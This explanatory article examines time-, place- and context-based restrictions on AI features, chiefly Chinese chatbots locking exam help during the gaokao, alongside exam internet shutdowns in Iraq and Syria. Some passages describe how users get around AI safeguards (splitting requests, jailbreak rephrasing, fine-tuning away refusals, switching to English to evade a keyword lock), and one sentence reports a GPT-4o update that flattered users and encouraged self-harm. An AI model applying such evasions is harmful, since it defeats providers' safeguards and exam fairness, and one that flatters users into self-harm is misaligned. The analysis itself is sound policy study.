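# Switching Off AI Capabilities by Time and Place

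## What it means to switch off a capability by time, place or context

A capability restriction is a rule that stops an AI model or app from performing one function while the rest keeps working. Providers and governments use such rules when a function is usually harmless but open to abuse at certain hours, in certain countries or for certain kinds of request. One example comes from China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. 伍 and 霍 (2026), in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* ("Is AI photo answering disabled during the gaokao?"), report that at 8:30 a.m. on 7 June 2026, outside an exam site in Shenzhen, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily sent a picture of a mock exam paper to Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. On one phone, Doubao replied that the function was temporarily closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. On a second phone, the same picture produced only a notice that the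 image was unacceptable and the upload had failed.

The lock worked on Doubao that morning. It is harder to tell how much cheating it prevented, because a candidate with a hidden phone might have used a different chatbot, typed the question out, or never thought of using Doubao. The amount depends on what the restriction can detect, where it acts, and what people do once it has stopped them.

### The facts a restriction depends on

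A time restriction applies only during set hours or days. A place restriction applies only to users judged to be in a given country or area. A context restriction depends on what the request looks like, for example a photographed exam paper. Providers often combine them. In the 2025 exam, according to City News Service, the chatbot Kimi responded to every uploaded image with the same notice that the feature was unavailable during the exam, which is only a time restriction. During the same hours, Doubao could still identify ordinary landscape photos and rejected only exam questions, so it combined a time restriction with a context restriction.

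Time is easier to establish than place or context. The provider reads it from its own servers, so users can't get around the restriction by changing the clock on their phones. China has one official time, so a single schedule works for every exam hall. When users are in several time zones, the provider has to work out where they are before it can apply the right hours.

A provider can only estimate where a user is. Each internet connection has an IP address, a number that identifies it, and several companies maintain databases that match ranges of these numbers to places. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four such databases against 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country, but the median error in distance was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks,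 where operators may route customers from a wide region through shared equipment. A provider can therefore switch off a function for a whole country with some confidence, but only roughly for a single province or city, especially for users on mobile networks.

That accuracy holds for users who are not hiding their location. A virtual private network, or VPN, routes traffic through another computer so that the user appears to be somewhere else. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared to belong to VPNs before taking their measurements. Even a perfect database would correctly locate the VPN's computer without showing where the user is.

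Some rules apply to particular people, such as minors, so the provider also needs to know who the user is. It may ask for a government identity document or a credit card. Identity checks can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer limits on questions about pathogens.

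The nature of the request is the hardest fact to establish. Providers rely on a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. It may be a general language model instructed to judge the text, or a smaller model trained for that one job. Another kind, called a probe, needs less computing power and looks for telltale patterns in the chatbot's internal computations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users can get past classifiers of the first kind by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. If an exam rule covers only photographs, candidates can get around it even more easily by typing the question.

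### Where a restriction can act

Internet and mobile companies, which may be under government orders, run the network between the user and the chatbot. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, explain why blocks at this point are coarse. Encryption hides the content of a connection from these companies. They can still see the IP addresses at either end and the size and timing of the data, but they cannot tell a photographed exam question from a holiday snapshot. A network operator can therefore cut off a chatbot or the whole internet, but has no good way to cut off just one of the chatbot's functions.

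Network blocks can also affect unrelated websites, because websites often share an IP address. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, from the censorship-measurement project OONI, found that blocking 4 to 20 IP addresses in a one-hour window during match broadcasts affected more than 400,000 web domains, including those of sites that defend human rights.

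The provider's service, meaning its app and servers, is a much better place for a fine-grained rule, because requests arrive there in readable form, along with the account, IP address and time. A scheduled lock like Doubao's almost certainly operates there. But such a lock applies to only one provider. Someone locked out of Doubao can open another app a few seconds later, so the lock helps only if that app has one too.

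A developer can also train the model on examples in which it declines certain requests. The restriction then applies wherever the model runs. But the model can follow a rule about hours or countries only if the provider's software adds the date or the user's location to its input, so trained refusal suits context restrictions best. Rephrased prompts, or "jailbreaks", can also get past the refusals. Developers can patch these, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that doing so can leave a model refusing legitimate medical questions. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can remove the refusals altogether.

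That last weakness matters most for an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any outside filter that ships with such a model, and that nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. When a 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model on OpenAI's own servers, turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The developer cannot enforce a time or place restriction on a copy that runs on somebody's own computer. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which the user can undo with further training.

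Developers respond by stacking safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still block access. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as defence-in-depth, with measures during training, at deployment and in later monitoring. Stacking helps on a service the developer runs, but it doesn't restrict other services a user might turn to.

### How much misuse a restriction prevents

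Three quantities are enough for a rough estimate. Coverage is the share of would-be misusers whose first choice is a service that applies the restriction. The catch rate is the share of forbidden attempts on a restricted service that the restriction stops. Displacement is the share of people stopped on one service who then get the same help elsewhere. Together they give:

**share of misuse prevented = coverage × catch rate × (1 − displacement)**

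In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want to cheat with a chatbot. Coverage is 0.9, so 900 of them first try a service with a lock. The catch rate is 0.8, so the lock stops 720. Displacement is 0.5, so 360 of those find the same help elsewhere and 360 do not. The restriction therefore prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36, or 36%, of the cheating, even though coverage and the catch rate are both high. Raising the catch rate to 1 would increase the result only to 45%. Closing off the alternatives instead, which would reduce displacement to zero, would increase it to 72%.

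Real data that fit all three terms are rare, but data on age checks for pornography sites in the United States come close. Since 2023, 25 states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded in most of these states by blocking every visitor with a local IP address, while its rivals XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The tracking software ran on their own devices, so it recorded visits even through a VPN.

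Before the blocks, about 51% of the time spent on the top 25 adult sites went to sites that later restricted access, which gives a coverage of 0.51. About 59% of that time continued afterwards, so the catch rate was about 0.41. According to the study, VPNs are the likely explanation, although their use could not be observed directly. Half of the time that did stop moved to sites without restrictions, a displacement of 0.5. Multiplying the coverage, the catch rate and the share that was not displaced gives about 0.10, so roughly a tenth of the original viewing ended.

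That calculation measures time, whereas the definitions above count people and attempts. The panel also included only adults, although the laws were meant for minors, so the figures show how adults respond to a block but not how well the laws protected children. Indirect evidence on teenagers is mixed. Viewing fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, but it fell more in households with children than in those without.

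The formula is simple bookkeeping, and it rests on several assumptions:

- **People try their usual service first.** If a provider announces a lock weeks ahead, some cheats will go straight to an unrestricted app, and a coverage figure from before the announcement will be too high.
- **Each person tries once.** The catch rate counts attempts, while coverage and displacement count people. Suppose that the lock in the invented case stops each attempt with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, and that everyone tries five times. Only about 33% of users then fail every time, and the share of cheating prevented drops from 36% to about 15%. A lock that refuses all images will refuse the fifth as surely as the first, but classifiers and trained refusals are less consistent. Tests cited in the *International AI Safety Report* show sophisticated attackers getting past safeguards about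 half of the time when they have ten attempts.
- **Delay does not help the misuser.** This is reasonable for an exam, since an answer that arrives after the papers are in is worthless. It fails where the help is just as useful the next morning, because a time restriction then postpones the misuse and prevents little of it.
- **Every misuser counts the same.** With exam cheats that is roughly fair. Where a handful of determined people could do most of the damage, and those same people are the likeliest to find a way round, the formula overstates the protection.

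However, the formula understates the benefit of a lock in one respect, because it leaves out deterrence. It doesn't count people who hear of the lock and never try.

### Overblocking

The formula also doesn't account for downsides such as overblocking, where a restriction refuses legitimate users because it cannot tell them from the intended targets. When misuse is rare, overblocking can be severe even with a good classifier.

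Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 photographed questions during exam hours, and 100 of them are attempts to cheat. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate questions will block about 10,000 of them. Even if it also catches every attempt to cheat, about 99% of its refusals will be wrongful. To bring wrongful refusals down to the number of cheating attempts, the provider would need a false-flag rate of about 0.01%.

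Some classifiers do far better than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter against dangerous requests that refused 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 trial on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a million photo questions would lead to about 500 refusals. Exam photos are probably harder to classify, because a photographed exam question can look identical to a photographed homework question, while most everyday traffic looks nothing like a dangerous request.

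*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmful requests and on harmless ones matched to them by topic. With thresholds set on other data, the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests, and the study's reference probes blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 (13% to 26%). Low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to these closer comparisons. Even the 1% in the illustration may therefore be optimistic for a chatbot that has to separate exam papers from homework.

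A provider that cannot tell photographed exam questions from other images can refuse every image for a few hours, as Kimi did. This requires no classifier and lets no photographed question through, but it also turns away every user who sends a picture for an innocent reason. During the 2025 gaokao, those users included university students, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

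## Chinese chatbots during the university entrance exam, 2025 and 2026

The cheating these locks are meant to prevent is older than chatbots. On 7 June 2021, during the maths paper of the gaokao, a candidate surnamed Wu in Wuhan's Huangpi district photographed some of the questions with a phone and sent them to Xiaoyuan Souti, an app that looks up answers to homework questions. 21英语网's *手机进考场?* (2021) ("A phone in the exam hall?") reports the official findings that Wu hid the phone in a thin piece of clothing, held both hands high during the security check, and later kept the phone under the scratch paper. Wu uploaded the questions 46 minutes into the exam, with 74 minutes left to copy down an answer.

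Wu received no answer. The company behind the app said that its staff had spotted the suspected exam questions while monitoring the system, that the app had returned no results, and that they had reported the user after the exam. The local education bureau confirmed the cheating from video of the hall. The authorities cancelled all of Wu's exam results and replaced the invigilators. An employee of the local exam office suggested that the jamming equipment had failed to block the phone's 5G signal.

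The security check, the invigilators and apparently the jammer all failed on the same afternoon, which left the app as the last barrier, though it may not have been much of one. Xiaoyuan Souti searched a database of existing questions, so it might have found no match for a new exam question. A chatbot works out the answer, so it doesn't need a match. 三北 (2026), in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿* ("From full marks in gaokao maths to AI help with university applications"), gave the 2026 papers to Yuanbao, a chatbot from the technology company Tencent, which scored 150 out of 150 in maths and 142 out of 150 in Chinese.

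Regulators suspended homework-answer apps in December 2021. Lee (2021), in *Chinese regulators suspend homework answer search apps*, mentions the Wuhan case as background and reports that two companies, Tipaipai and Afanti, had already announced in August that they were dropping the feature. Those measures removed the function all year round. People use general chatbots to read photographs for many other purposes, so providers have more reason to block only exam questions, and only during the exam.

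### The locks of June 2025

By the 2025 exam, which ran from 7 to 10 June with about 13.4 million candidates, the best-known Chinese chatbots had some kind of lock. The companies made no official statements about the locks, according to a Guardian report that Mothership cites, so most of the evidence comes from people who tried the apps. Ding's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025) describes how several chatbots responded, including two that were still reading photographs on 9 June. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) summarises tests that Southern Metropolis Daily ran during the exam. The main accounts of DeepSeek are zhangxinyue's *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (2025) and Jiang's *AI Silenced for Gaokao in China... But There's a Catch* (2025).

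| Service | Refused during exam hours | Still worked | What users saw | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Photos of exam questions | Other photos | The picture was "not in compliance with rules" | Clock and image |
| Qwen (Alibaba's Tongyi app) | Questions about photographed papers | Other photos | The service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June | Clock and image |
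| Quark (Alibaba) | Its question-answering service | General image recognition | Wording not reported | Clock and function |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Analysis or summaries of images | Not reported | The function was unavailable during gaokao hours, with good wishes to candidates | Clock |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | All images | Not reported | The function was unavailable, to keep the exam fair | Clock |
| DeepSeek | Image uploads and exam-style questions in Chinese | Exam-style questions in English, and more general prompts | "Feature unavailable" | Clock and keywords |

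The last column is inferred from what each service refused and accepted. The evidence for a keyword trigger comes from zhangxinyue, who found that major platforms had disabled replies to prompts containing the word "gaokao" or the names of exam subjects. DeepSeek was the strictest but still gave fairly good answers to more general prompts. A word filter takes little compute and covers typed questions, which a lock on images misses. But it responds more to a question's label than to its content, so it can miss an algebra problem that doesn't contain the word "gaokao" and might well refuse a parent who asks when the gaokao maths paper ends.

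Users also had to work out what a refusal meant. Ding reports that Doubao called the picture non-compliant. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) quotes a much clearer Doubao notice from the same exam, saying that question answering was suspended for fairness and would return after the test. Perhaps Doubao had one filter on uploads and a separate switch for question answering, each with its own message. Someone who saw only the vaguer notice could not tell from it that the same picture would be accepted a few hours later.

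### The locks of June 2026

The companies announced more in advance in 2026. On 29 May, nine days before the exam, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the main AI platforms would stay open but apply "special controls" to exam-related features. According to Asia Business Daily, the platforms would block photo recognition and explanations only during the exam's time slots from 7 to 10 June, and would keep answering everyday questions. Online homework tools for school pupils would also restrict question answering, which matters because a homework app is an obvious alternative to a chatbot.

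Accounts differ on whether the 2026 locks applied to text. 邢砚薷 (2026), in *高考AI“限时静音”背后* ("Behind the timed muting of AI during the gaokao"), reports that Doubao, Yuanbao and others had disabled essay generation, among other functions. 王璐 (2026), in *大厂AI，激战高考* ("Big tech's AI battles over the gaokao"), reports that typed conversation was unaffected and that users could still identify scenery and food from photos. 王 published on 8 June, during the exam, and 邢 on the day before it began, so 王 was better placed to know which functions worked. Both could be right if the chatbots allowed typed conversation but blocked requests for exam essays.

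王 also gives an example of chatbot use that a narrow lock still allows. In 2025, a candidate left the physics paper close to collapse, expecting a score of about 70. Before the next paper, the candidate turned to a chatbot, which advised putting physics aside and concentrating on the remaining papers, advice the candidate found obvious but steadying. A ban on chatbots for the whole exam period would have prevented that conversation.

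### Who ordered the locks

The Chinese government has publicly demanded action against cheating with AI. Whether it ordered these particular locks is less clear.

The strongest suggestion of an official order comes from a Shandong broadcaster's commentary of 6 June 2026, *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* ("Technology for good: AI locked up during the gaokao"). In it, 张晶晶, 林柟 and 张天舒 (2026) describe a collective effort to restrain AI, from government supervision to the platforms. They cite an earlier document in which the Ministry of Education and four other departments called for measures against academic fraud and exam cheating with AI, but they also call the lock an industry consensus.

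They are probably referring to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry issued in April with four other government bodies. Most of the plan promotes AI in schools. Its parts on training, teaching and infrastructure call for AI to help set, supervise and grade exams, and don't require chatbot companies to disable anything during exam hours. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) notes that the plan also requires AI applications to be safe, trustworthy and controllable. A company could take that as a reason for a lock, but the requirement doesn't specify which functions to disable or when.

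Other official announcements were mainly about candidates and fraudulent sellers. In May 2025 the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry announced a crackdown on exaggerated "AI prediction" products, fake preparation materials and related scams, according to zhangxinyue. In April 2026 the same three bodies and others held a conference on exam security and promised to act against high-tech cheating.

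Company staff, meanwhile, said they had not received an order. *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”？* ("Will AI tools be disabled during the gaokao?"; 陈垠杉, 2026) summarises calls that Red Star News made to several companies on 26 May 2026. Doubao's customer service said that photo answering would be unavailable during the exam, but that it had not yet received a notice. A manager at Baidu had no notice of any limits on Wenxin, the company's chatbot. An employee of iFlytek, another AI developer, had no definite news but expected every large model to have restrictions. Eleven days later, 张 and colleagues listed Wenxin among the chatbots that had restricted or suspended exam functions.

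These denials do not rule out an official instruction. A customer service agent may not know what a regulator has told the company's lawyers, and "not yet" suggests that the agent expected a notice, which could have arrived after the calls. Still, Doubao's staff knew about the lock before they knew of any instruction, as one would expect if the company was repeating what it had done the year before. CCTV then got much the same answer from every platform it contacted, which suggests some coordination, either by officials or among the companies.

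An industry insider described the 2025 locks to zhangxinyue as "a deliberate downgrade" and "a governance decision". 邢 calls the 2026 locks self-discipline. The explanation probably lies between the two, with regulators making it plain that they would not tolerate a scandal and companies acting without waiting for a detailed order. Unlike a published order, an informal expectation doesn't show which services have to comply. It reaches the large companies that officials talk to, but a small developer may never hear of it.

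### What the journalists' tests showed

The Southern Metropolis Daily reporters tried Doubao on two phones in Shenzhen in 2026. Once the exam had started, they sent the same screenshot of a mock paper to Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek. 伍 and 霍 report that these chatbots also refused, with notices that the function was temporarily closed or that they could not answer such content for the moment.

The screenshot came from a mock paper, so the locks must have reacted to exam questions or images in general, not only to a list of the real questions. This made them hard to evade by cropping or rewording a leaked question, but it also meant they could not distinguish a cheat from a younger pupil doing a practice paper.

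The test used only one image and apparently one attempt per app, with no ordinary photo for comparison and no typed version of the question. It showed that four large services had active restrictions, but not how hard those restrictions were to get round. The newspaper's 2025 tests showed more about what triggered the restrictions, because they included pictures unrelated to the exam.

Jiang's 2025 test for That's, an English-language magazine in China, did get past DeepSeek's block by using English. The chatbot replied that the feature was unavailable when the magazine entered gaokao-style questions in Chinese, but it answered similar questions in English, including maths problems. Jiang doesn't say how many questions the magazine tried or whether the English ones were exact translations, so the test can't show what share of exam questions the block catches. The result fits with what zhangxinyue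 found, since both translation and a more general prompt would remove the Chinese words that trigger a keyword filter.

How much these gaps matter depends on who is using the chatbot. Even a lock that covers only photographs in Chinese apps is a serious obstacle for a candidate cheating in the exam room. Lee explains that people like photo search because it spares them from typing difficult characters, symbols and equations. A candidate with a phone under the scratch paper can photograph a question in a second, but typing out a geometry problem or translating it into English takes minutes, with an invigilator nearby.

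The restrictions are a much smaller obstacle for an accomplice. 张 and colleagues describe the threat as a candidate who secretly photographs the questions and a helper outside who asks an AI and sends back the answers. The helper can type the questions without an invigilator watching, and can try one app after another until something works.

Foreign chatbots are another alternative. zhangxinyue notes that ChatGPT and Claude could still answer gaokao-style questions in 2025. Users in mainland China normally need a VPN or something similar to reach ChatGPT, but many students were already managing this in 2023. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes an admissions counsellor in Suzhou with more than two dozen students who had left language cramming schools to prepare with ChatGPT.

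Southern Metropolis Daily and That's tested only the consumer products of well-known companies, not two other ways to reach a model. The first is a small app built on a developer interface, which many AI companies sell access to and which lets other software send requests directly to the model. Such an app would have a lock only if the AI company applied it to the interface too, or if the app's developer added one. The second is an open-weight model run on a laptop, such as those published by Alibaba and DeepSeek, which a lock on an app would not affect.

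### University students

Candidates who followed the rules had no phone with them, so nearly everyone who was refused help during exam hours was not taking the exam. In 2025 the loudest complaints came from university students, many of whom were preparing for their own finals that week. The locks became public mainly through their posts, according to the Guardian report cited by Mothership. One widely shared line, quoted by zhangxinyue, was "College students are the real victims of the Gaokao". Other students begged the companies to let them use AI to get through their finals.

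Most Chinese universities ban chatbots in the exam room but differ on their use for study and research, so many of the complaints may have come from people doing something their universities allowed. The locks could not identify these users, because a photo of a university maths problem looks much like a photo of a school one. In principle, providers could have checked identities and left the function on for university students, but a university student outside the exam hall could then have used it to help a candidate.

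The harm to each student was modest, and small compared with that of removing the function for good, as the homework apps did in 2021. The locks applied only while exams were in progress, on four days at most, and Doubao reopened the function after each session. Someone revising at three in the afternoon could wait until five or type the question instead.

An angry Weibo post is also evidence of displacement. The writer could no longer upload pictures to DeepSeek and planned to download ChatGPT again. One post is not enough to tell how many others did the same, but this user thought switching was worthwhile with only homework at stake and no reason to hide. Someone determined to cheat on the exam has a stronger motive to switch.

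### Smart glasses

Smart glasses have changed the problem since the Wuhan case, because they let a candidate photograph a paper and read the answer without touching a phone. *AI时代如何防考试作弊* ("How to prevent exam cheating in the age of AI", 谭思静 and 李超, 2026) describes a trial at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology at the end of 2025. A team led by Zhang Jun and Meng Zili had a student sit a final exam in computer networking while wearing glasses connected to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The student only had to look down at the paper for the camera to photograph it. A phone app then sent the picture to the model on a remote server, and the answer appeared on the lens. The student finished in 30 minutes and scored 92.5, higher than 95% of the class.

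The trial shows what a candidate could gain if every other safeguard failed. It also shows the limits of the Chinese locks, which don't cover the foreign model the glasses used. But the glasses depended on a phone and a working connection, so finding the phone or jamming its signal would have made them useless.

University exams have weaker defences. On 1 July 2026, invigilators at South China Agricultural University removed a student in black-framed glasses less than ten minutes into a final exam, and the university said it had dealt with several such cases. Another invigilator saw a student's glasses switch on just after the papers went out, but did not feel able to make the student work without them. A pair costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan, but students can rent one for 20 to 70 yuan a day.

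A device that worked without any connection would defeat both the jammers and the chatbot locks, but there is little evidence that one exists. In an online discussion that 谭 and 李 quote, a seller promoted a button-shaped gadget as cheaper and less conspicuous than glasses. Asked whether it worked in a room with a jammer, the seller said it did, but didn't explain how and had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The gadget might use a frequency that the jammers don't block, as the phone in Wuhan apparently did, or it might not work at all. A small open-weight model could technically run on the device itself, though it would probably be much weaker than the model in the Hong Kong trial.

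The makers of the glasses could also add their own lock. According to zhangxinyue, Zhu Mingming, the head of the smart-glasses company Rokid, suggested in 2025 that the simplest countermeasures were to block the signal or disable functions. Such a lock would apply no matter which chatbot the wearer used, including foreign ones. But it would have to work on every brand, and the maker would need to know when and where an exam was being held.

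For the 2026 gaokao, the authorities relied mainly on inspection. CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026) reports eyewear checks in several provinces. According to 吳立言's *中國高考多地啟用AI巡查系統* ("AI patrol systems in use at gaokao sites in many parts of China", 2026), candidates took off their glasses in front of a surveillance camera and put them in a set place, and an invigilator examined their shape and size and looked for electronics. Under the ministry's rules, bringing a phone, smart watch or smart glasses into the exam room counts as cheating even if the candidate never uses the device, so invigilators do not have to prove what appeared on a lens.

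### What the locks add to searches and jammers

The chatbot lock matters only if a candidate can get a device into the exam hall, use it unnoticed, and find a signal. The gaokao has defences against each of these steps. Jiang lists metal detectors, security gates that scan for hidden electronics, and 5G blockers around the halls. In Guangdong, software also monitors the camera feeds for more than 40 kinds of suspicious behaviour.

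Some invented numbers show how few those might be. Global Times' *2026 gaokao kicks off with high-tech support, expanded academic options for candidates* (2026) reports around 12.9 million candidates. Suppose one in 10,000 of them, or 1,290 people, tries to use a hidden device. If the door check misses one in ten, 129 get inside. If the jammer fails for one in ten of those, about 13 have a connection. A lock that prevents 36% of the remaining cheating would then stop about 5 people in the whole country. Without the door checks and jammers, the same lock would stop about 464.

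The example assumes that each defence fails independently, which is too optimistic. A jammer that misses 5G misses it for every phone in the hall, and invigilators who are careless at the door may be careless later too. Real failures therefore probably cluster, as they did in Wuhan, and a lock is most useful where several defences fail together. It is also the only one of these defences that does not depend on a site's staff and equipment.

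Xie Yongjiang, who directs an institute of internet governance and law in Beijing, similarly warns in remarks quoted by Shan that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in an exam "infinitely". The point is sound, although the word is too strong. Before chatbots, a stolen photo of a maths paper was of little use without a helper who was good at maths. Now any helper with a phone can get answers from a chatbot and send them to many candidates at once. The locks make skill at maths necessary again only for helpers who can't find an unlocked chatbot.

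Some Chinese internet users thought the locks unnecessary because exam security was already strict, according to Asia Business Daily. Many others replied that traditional surveillance was no longer enough because devices are easy to hide and chatbots answer quickly. Neither side had data to support its view. zhangxinyue wrote in June 2025 that there was no publicly reported case of cheating with AI in the gaokao. That could mean that the locks worked, that searches and jammers had already prevented cheating, or that nobody caught the cheats.

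These explanations are difficult to tell apart because the companies applied the locks across the country at the same time, which left no province without a lock to use as a comparison. The companies could still use their own records to count how many exam photos they refused and check whether the same accounts then typed the question instead. Records from a rival app could show whether its traffic jumped during exam hours. None of the companies or news outlets covering the locks has given such figures.

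The records could also help to catch cheats. In 2021 the maker of Xiaoyuan Souti gave the authorities its screenshots and data, which were useful whether or not the app had deliberately withheld an answer. A real exam question uploaded while the exam is under way is strong evidence that someone has smuggled a picture out of an exam hall. A lock that refuses every image before examining it would lose that evidence unless the company kept copies, which would mean storing the private photos of many people who had nothing to do with the exam.

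The companies have reasons for the locks besides preventing cheating. According to zhangxinyue, any suggestion that a chatbot had helped a candidate during the exam could become a political crisis, and a wrong answer to a gaokao question could provoke a public backlash. A lock protects a company from both risks, even if everyone who wants to cheat switches to another app. That may be why the companies repeated the locks in 2026 without publishing any evidence that the 2025 locks had reduced cheating.

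China may be the only country that has asked AI providers for an exam lock. Ding, Jiang and Asia Business Daily all write for international readers and mention no other country that has done so, though that is only weak evidence. Iraq and Syria have cut off internet access nationwide during exams, which requires no cooperation from chatbot companies.

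## Nationwide internet shutdowns during exams in Iraq and Syria

In an exam shutdown, a government orders internet access cut during exam hours. This is much blunter than the Chinese locks because it blocks every website and messaging app as well as every online chatbot. A VPN doesn't help, since it also needs a working connection. *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams* (Cupler, 2022) dates the first documented cases to 2015, when the authorities in Iraq and Syria cut access to control exam leaks.

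That was years before the first popular chatbots, and the governments were mainly worried about leaked papers. Someone who handles the papers early in the morning can photograph one and post it to a messaging app, where thousands of candidates can read it before the exam. Iraq's shutdowns in 2026 ended by 7:30 a.m. They could stop such a photograph from spreading, but would not stop a candidate from using a chatbot later in the morning.

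### How a government takes a country offline

The education ministry usually asks the communications ministry to shut down the internet. Cloudflare's *Exam-ining recent Internet shutdowns in Syria, Iraq, and Algeria* (2024) quotes an Iraqi announcement of 19 May 2024 that the internet would be shut off from 6 to 8 a.m. on exam days, "based on higher directives and at the request of the Ministry of Education". Cloudflare can observe these shutdowns from outside the country because it carries traffic for many of the world's websites.

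In 2023, Iraq's communications ministry refused to shut down the internet for exams, and Cloudflare (2023) mentions a reported commitment on 15 May to keep it on that exam season. But on 1 June, the monitoring group NetBlocks (2023) recorded a cut across most of Iraq from 4 to 8 a.m.

Once the ministries agree, the order goes to the companies that run the networks. The public may get little notice. In 2026 Iraq's communications ministry announced the cuts on 19 May, and the first came the next morning. Syrian Telecom, the state operator, gave more warning in 2024 by publishing a timetable on Facebook that listed the hours of each cut and the subject of that day's exam.

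The simplest way to carry out the order is to withdraw routes. The internet consists of separately run networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which IP addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so computers everywhere can find a path to each address. When a network withdraws its announcements, those paths disappear and nobody outside can send anything to its customers.

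This works well in Syria because Syrian Telecom runs the only two networks that announce addresses to the rest of the world. During the 2024 cuts, Cloudflare saw the number of announced addresses fall to zero or nearly zero. Traffic could still leave the country, but replies could not get back in. Phones and laptops kept retrying their requests to look up websites such as Facebook, so requests to Cloudflare's look-up service rose sharply.

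Iraq is harder to switch off because it has more than 150 networks. In 2024 its traffic fell by about 87% during the cuts, and more than 30 networks lost all their traffic. But the number of announced IP addresses fell by only 20–25% in several of the cuts, and by closer to 2% in a few others. Many operators must therefore have left their routes in place and stopped the traffic another way. They may have discarded data bound for certain addresses, broken connections after reading the name of the website, or refused to look up website names. Cloudflare could not tell which. It adds that the government could apply such blocks at shared junctions, such as the country's internet exchange, which would cut off many smaller operators without any action on their part.

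Part of the remaining 13% came from the Kurdistan Region in the north, which has its own government and exam timetable. Salar (2026), in *Internet Services to Be Suspended During Grade 12 Examination Days*, reports that the region's transport and communications ministry ordered internet cuts from 6:30 to 7:30 a.m. on five exam days in 2026, again at the request of its education ministry.

### How outsiders detect a shutdown

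Observers abroad look for a sudden fall in traffic, in announced routes or in the number of addresses that respond to a test signal. Cloudflare publishes its traffic data through its Radar service. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) project provides a second set of measurements, and NetBlocks scans a country's addresses in real time.

These measurements show that a network's traffic has dropped, but not why. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, compares a power failure in Tanzania in June 2026 with the internet blackout the government imposed during the October 2025 election, and finds the two nearly identical in Cloudflare's data. Exam shutdowns are easier to attribute because traffic falls and recovers at the hours in an official timetable, and does so again on the next exam day.

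Small shutdowns are more likely to go unnoticed. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) sorts shutdowns into those that an authority or operator has acknowledged, those that independent measurements confirm, and those known only from local reports. The last group includes many shutdowns limited to a single district or to mobile networks, where there are few measuring points and traffic is harder to locate.

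### Iraq's record in 2026

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, records individual shutdowns on a site called Pulse. Its entry for 20 May 2026 describes the first shutdown of Iraq's exam season, from 6:00 to 7:30 a.m., and lists eight middle-school exams up to 14 June. The Internet Society (2026) expected a shutdown on each exam day. Eight vocational-school exams followed between 13 June and 4 July, with shutdowns planned for the same hours.

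The government shortened the cut to 50 minutes (6:20 to 7:10) for the second round of middle-school exams, which had 15 exams between 26 August and 12 September. If every exam in these three timetables had its own cut, the country would have been offline for 16 × 90 + 15 × 50 = 2,190 minutes, or 36.5 hours. With 90-minute cuts throughout, the total would have been 46.5 hours.

In a video message, the communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, confirmed the cuts and promised to work on a digital system that would make them unnecessary. According to the Internet Society, the system would remove the need to distribute exams centrally. That promise shows that the government thinks the cuts protect exam papers on their way from the ministry to the exam hall.

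At least one planned cut seems not to have happened. In its entry for 1 July, the Internet Society notes that a cut in the same vocational series was due on "July 28", but that measurements showed no substantial drop in traffic. The series ended on 4 July, so the intended date was almost certainly 28 June. But Ohlsen lists 28 June among the days when Cloudflare saw a government shutdown in Iraq.

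A cut in the Kurdistan Region may explain the contradiction. The region had scheduled one for 28 June, and a regional cut could appear in Cloudflare's records without much reducing nationwide traffic. The explanation isn't perfect, because Ohlsen says the Iraqi outages lasted about 90 minutes and the Kurdish ones were due to last an hour. Either way, an announcement doesn't prove that a cut took place, and competent observers can disagree about whether one did.

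### Syria's change to mobile cuts

Until 2025, Syria normally shut down all internet access during exams. In 2021, the cuts lasted four and a half hours a day for about three weeks, according to Cupler. The Internet Society (2024) recorded that the country was offline from 6:00 to 11:00 a.m. on 26 May 2024. On 13 June, the last exam day, the authorities also planned to switch off mobile telecommunications from 8:00 to 9:00, during a general internet cut from 6:00 to 10:00.

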